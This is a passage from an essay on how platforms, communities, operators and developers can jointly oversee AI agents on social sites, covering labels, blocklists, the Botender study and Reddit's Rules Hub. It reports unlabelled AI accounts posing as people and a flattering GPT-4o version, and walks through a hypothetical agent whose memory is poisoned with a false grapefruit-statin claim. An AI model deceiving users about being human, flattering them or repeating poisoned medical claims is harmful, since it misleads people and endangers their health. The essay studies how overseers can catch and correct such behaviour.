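Bluesky's own rules for agents are mostly about manners. Bluesky asks bots to like, repost or reply only when a user has tagged them, and its developer guidelines count bulk automated interactions as spam. AT Protocol's *Build an Agent* shows developers how to label an account as a "bot", but the label is voluntary. The blog astral100 reports that about 59% of the agents its author has tracked are labelled. This is an informal count, and the true share is probably lower, because unlabelled agents are harder to find. The blog also describes a group of unlabelled AI accounts that pose as people, including a nurse and a father, and chat with one another about hiking.

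Declaring an agent can also backfire. astral100 describes Amebo, a clearly labelled bot that answered questions about a conference until Bluesky suspended it on its first day. Its creator appealed and got no reply, though the account eventually came back. Operators who hear such stories have less reason to use the label, even if this one suspension was bad luck.

More seriously, labels protect only the people who subscribe to them. If an agent gives dangerous medical advice, everyone else can still read it unless the company removes it. Services that judge posts also miss accounts that never post. Post-X Society's *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) describes an open server that the Dutch group set up as a trap on Bluesky's network. Over two months, 223 fake accounts registered there. They posted nothing but followed an average of 36 accounts each, often the same ones, to make those accounts look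 popular. The group could see the pattern easily because it ran the server.

### Separate servers that share blocklists

Mastodon has no network-wide rule for agents. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* describes marking an unattended account as "Automated" as a matter of politeness. Individual servers can require more. *Bot and Post Automation*, the policy of the Hachyderm server, requires operators to verify each bot with the server and mark it clearly so that people can opt out. Rundle's *So you want to make a fediverse bot?* advises limiting most announcement bots to three posts a day, because a busy one can fill a small server's feed.

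Some other sites require a contact person. The *Automation Guidelines* of tucson.social, a small community site, require the owner's name and contact details in the bot's profile. X's *Developer Agreement* requires automated accounts to state who operates them.

Mastodon servers can also block one another, and moderators share lists of servers worth blocking. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,807 servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons. Of the servers that gave reasons, 70% mentioned spam, 50% harassment and 47% bots. Moderators do use blocks against bots, but the study didn't measure whether blocking reduced the harm.

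Shared blocklists save work, especially when a tool such as FediCheck applies updates automatically. One moderator valued this because nobody on their small server had time to do it by hand. Another distrusted the lists and did not want to use "someone else's moral judgment" to block a whole community. A third participant thought a mistaken block was "not the end of the world", since people could complain and the server could reconnect.

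The main weakness of using blocklists against agents is that each block covers a whole server. If one agent misbehaves on a server with 5,000 accounts, blocking the server also cuts off the other 4,999. Two of the moderators wanted to block mastodon.social, a large server that they considered badly moderated, but this would have separated their members from a huge number of people. For a lone agent, suspending its account works better. Blocklists are more useful against servers that exist mainly to host bots, although the owner can start again under a new name.

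### Agents that a community designs itself

Communities can also shape how agents behave by building their own. Many bots on Discord, a chat service where groups run their own spaces, come from outside developers who don't know the group's customs. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets members write a bot's instructions in ordinary language.

A member proposes a task, specifying when the bot should act (the trigger) and what it should do (the action). A language model then looks for wording that is vague, too narrow or likely to have side effects on the community. It writes example messages that expose these problems and shows members how the bot would reply. For example, members may think a rule against "inappropriate language" is clear until they see how the bot responds to a rude joke. Members vote on the replies, edit the instructions and test again.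 The system also reruns saved examples after each edit, so members can see whether fixing one fault has brought back another. By default, a change takes effect once it has three votes in favour.

In a test, 90 people rated how well each example revealed ways to improve the bot. Botender's examples averaged 4.1, compared with 3.5 for ordinary test cases. Kuo and colleagues then gave the system to 31 people on six Discord servers for five days. These participants made 137 proposals and put 69 tasks into use. One bot told members of a research lab how to get into the building, and another answered angry messages in the voice of a cowboy calming his horse. Participants gave an average rating of 6.1 out of 7 when asked whether the bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture.

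These figures probably make the system look better than it is, because each participant received $100, had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, and rated their own work. On the largest server, only six of 429 members took part, and under the default setting three of them could have changed the bot for everyone.

Botender's main weakness for oversight is that the community ran the bots itself, and each bot handled one message at a time. Botender can't make a stranger's agent follow the community's instructions. However, a stranger's agent could be run through the community's saved examples before being admitted, and moderators would learn more from the results than from the operator's promises.

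### Dividing the six tasks

These arrangements suggest a way to divide oversight between platforms and communities. In the table, E marks a duty that someone has carried out with some success, and A marks one supported only by argument.

| Task | Host | Community | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Sets a minimum for the whole site (A) | Decides what agents may do in its space (E) | Puts the local rules in the agent's instructions (A) | Trains the model to respect local rules (A) |
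| Deciding who may enter | Identifies and labels agents (A) | Decides whether agents may enter (E) | Declares the agent and stays reachable (E) | – |
| Noticing breaches | Detects coordinated accounts (E) | Spots false or unsuitable posts (E) | Checks the agent's logs (A) | Looks for the same fault in other agents (A) |
| Imposing sanctions | Limits posting rates and closes accounts (E) | Removes posts and bars the agent locally (E) | Stops the agent (E) | – |
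| Hearing appeals | Reviews site-wide bans (A) | Reviews its own bans (A) | Answers for the agent (A) | – |
| Correcting the agent | Passes complaints to the operator (A) | Explains the error, with a source (A) | Changes the instructions (E) and deletes bad notes (A) | Corrects the model (E) and reports incidents (A) |

The evidence is strongest for detecting and stopping agents. Reddit's filters and Wikipedia's patrollers have both caught some agents, and Moltbook's posting rate limits worked immediately. MJ Rathbun's account became inactive after Shambaugh asked its operator to shut it down. Wikipedia's approval process shows that a community can decide which bots to admit and hold their operators accountable, though mainly for simple bots. xAI and OpenAI corrected their own systems within days, xAI by changing Grok's instructions and OpenAI by withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o.

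Identifying agents is marked A because labels miss any agent whose operator doesn't register it. There is even less evidence for appeals and the removal of bad notes. The division of oversight between platforms and communities is untested as a whole.

### A medical agent from entry to appeal

Suppose a pharmacy student wants to run an agent in a volunteer forum about medicines, one of thousands of communities on a large site. She registers it with the site, which labels the account and limits it to 20 answers a day. The forum's moderators test it on 50 old questions that experienced members have already answered. They then admit it on the condition that it cites a source in every answer and its profile gives her contact details.

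The agent does well for two months. Then it reads a post claiming that grapefruit juice is safe with every statin, a common type of cholesterol drug, and saves the claim to its memory. The claim is false because the juice can raise the level of some statins in the blood and make harmful side effects more likely. One in five of the agent's answers is about statins, and it now repeats the claim in each of them, which means it gives wrong advice four times a day.

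The host's software doesn't flag the agent, because its account is declared and it posts polite answers within the host's limit. The moderators' tests couldn't have caught the error either, since the agent picked up the claim after they were run. On the third day, a nurse who belongs to the forum spots the error. By then the agent has misled 12 people. At 200 answers a day it would have misled 120, so the host's limit reduced the harm even though its software missed the error.

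The moderators remove the 12 answers and bar the agent from the forum. They also post a correction under each question for people who have already read the answer. They send the student a source for the correct advice and ask the host to look for the same claim elsewhere. The host finds the agent repeating the claim in two other communities and pauses its account across the site.

The student stops the agent that evening and finds the saved note. She deletes it, along with a summary the agent had made from it, and asks about grapefruit juice again. If the agent now answers correctly, the note probably caused the error and the developer has little to fix. If the answer is still wrong, the fault may be in the model, and other people's agents could be giving the same advice. She sends the question and answer to the developer, who may have no duty to reply.

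She then appeals, showing the moderators the deleted note and the results of a new test, which adds ten questions on drug interactions to the original 50. A moderator who took no part in the ban readmits the agent on trial, but keeps it away from questions about interactions. The host lifts its pause, and the other two communities make their own decisions.

The outcome depended heavily on the student. If she had ignored the message, the agent would have stayed banned on this site but given the same advice on others. If she had never declared the agent, the moderators would have had no test results and nobody to contact, and the forum would have depended on the nurse.

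### What could go wrong

With four parties involved, each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues found this in teams of AI agents, whose members checked less than agents working alone. A host may leave medical claims to the moderators, while the moderators rely on the host's detector to catch them. A site can reduce this risk by giving each duty to one named party and setting a deadline and a default action if that party misses it. For example, the host could automatically pause any agent whose operator doesn't answer a moderator within 24 hours. This would sometimes pause a harmless agent because its operator was unavailable, but pausing an agent for a day usually does little harm.

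Shared blocklists could recreate the central power that separate servers are supposed to avoid. Zhang and colleagues describe one list, Seirdy Tier-0, that includes a server if it appears on at least 15 of 27 source lists, but the maintainer doesn't reveal whose lists they are. Some of these lists may be copied from one another. If 12 of them were copied from a thirteenth, one moderator's decision would count 13 times, and a server would need only two more blocks to be included. The maintainers of another list, CARIAD, acknowledge that it leans towards the views of the Global North.

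Subscribers can override a blocklist or drop it, but a blocked server can only wait for each subscriber to lift the block. List maintainers should therefore publish their sources and reasons, and let old entries expire unless somebody renews them. Several moderators whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted records of this kind, including whether a server had inherited a block from someone else's list.

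Small sites often have no host that can do its share of the oversight, and the German wiki that OpenAI's agents flooded had none. On Post-X Society's test server, new fake accounts rose from about seven a week in early September to 53 a week in November. The group was watching for them, but a hobbyist who had forgotten about a server would not have been. Small hosts can use someone else's blocklist or approve new members by hand. Eight of the 12 people whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed were on at least one server that approves members by hand. This is easy with seven applications a week but becomes tedious when there are 53 and most are from bots.

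Larger hosts can also help by cutting off neglected servers. Bluesky, for example, requires other services to follow its spam rules if they want to communicate with its own, so it has grounds to disconnect a server that nobody looks after. This protects the network but gives more power to its largest member. If a site has nobody to look after it, the safest course is to make it read-only.

Communities may also lose control of their rules by handing them to a language model. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, call this approach policy-as-prompt: moderators write a rule in plain language, and a model applies it to each post. But the model's developer has already given it instructions that take priority over the moderators' rule. A support group might allow frank descriptions of self-harm that help members talk about recovery,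 and find that the model still flags them. Moderators may then reword the rule until the model applies it as they intended, so the model's limits start to shape it. Neumann and colleagues also expect moderators who stop judging cases to lose the expertise they need to keep the rules suited to the community.

Their paper is an argument and reports no experiment, but Reddit's Rules Hub gives some reason to take the argument seriously. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub and two related tools will eventually take over enforcement from Automod, an older program that can match keywords set by moderators. Scott's *Reddit mods*, a brief and informal report, relays complaints that Rules Hub enforces only two of eight rules, along with pleas to keep Automod. According to Android Authority, Reddit itself doesn't consider Rules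 Hub ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

Moderators can keep control if they continue to decide some cases themselves. Rules Hub lets them preview a rule before switching it on and review logs of what the rule did. They could also judge 50 posts a week before looking at the model's decisions. If they disagreed with ten of those decisions, either the rule's wording or the model would need attention. Botender's method of generating awkward examples could help them find out which.

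Neumann and colleagues want models only to assist people's decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for a mistake. If volunteers had to decide on every post, they would lose much of the time the tool saves. A community could reasonably let the model remove obvious spam and have a person decide anything a member might contest.
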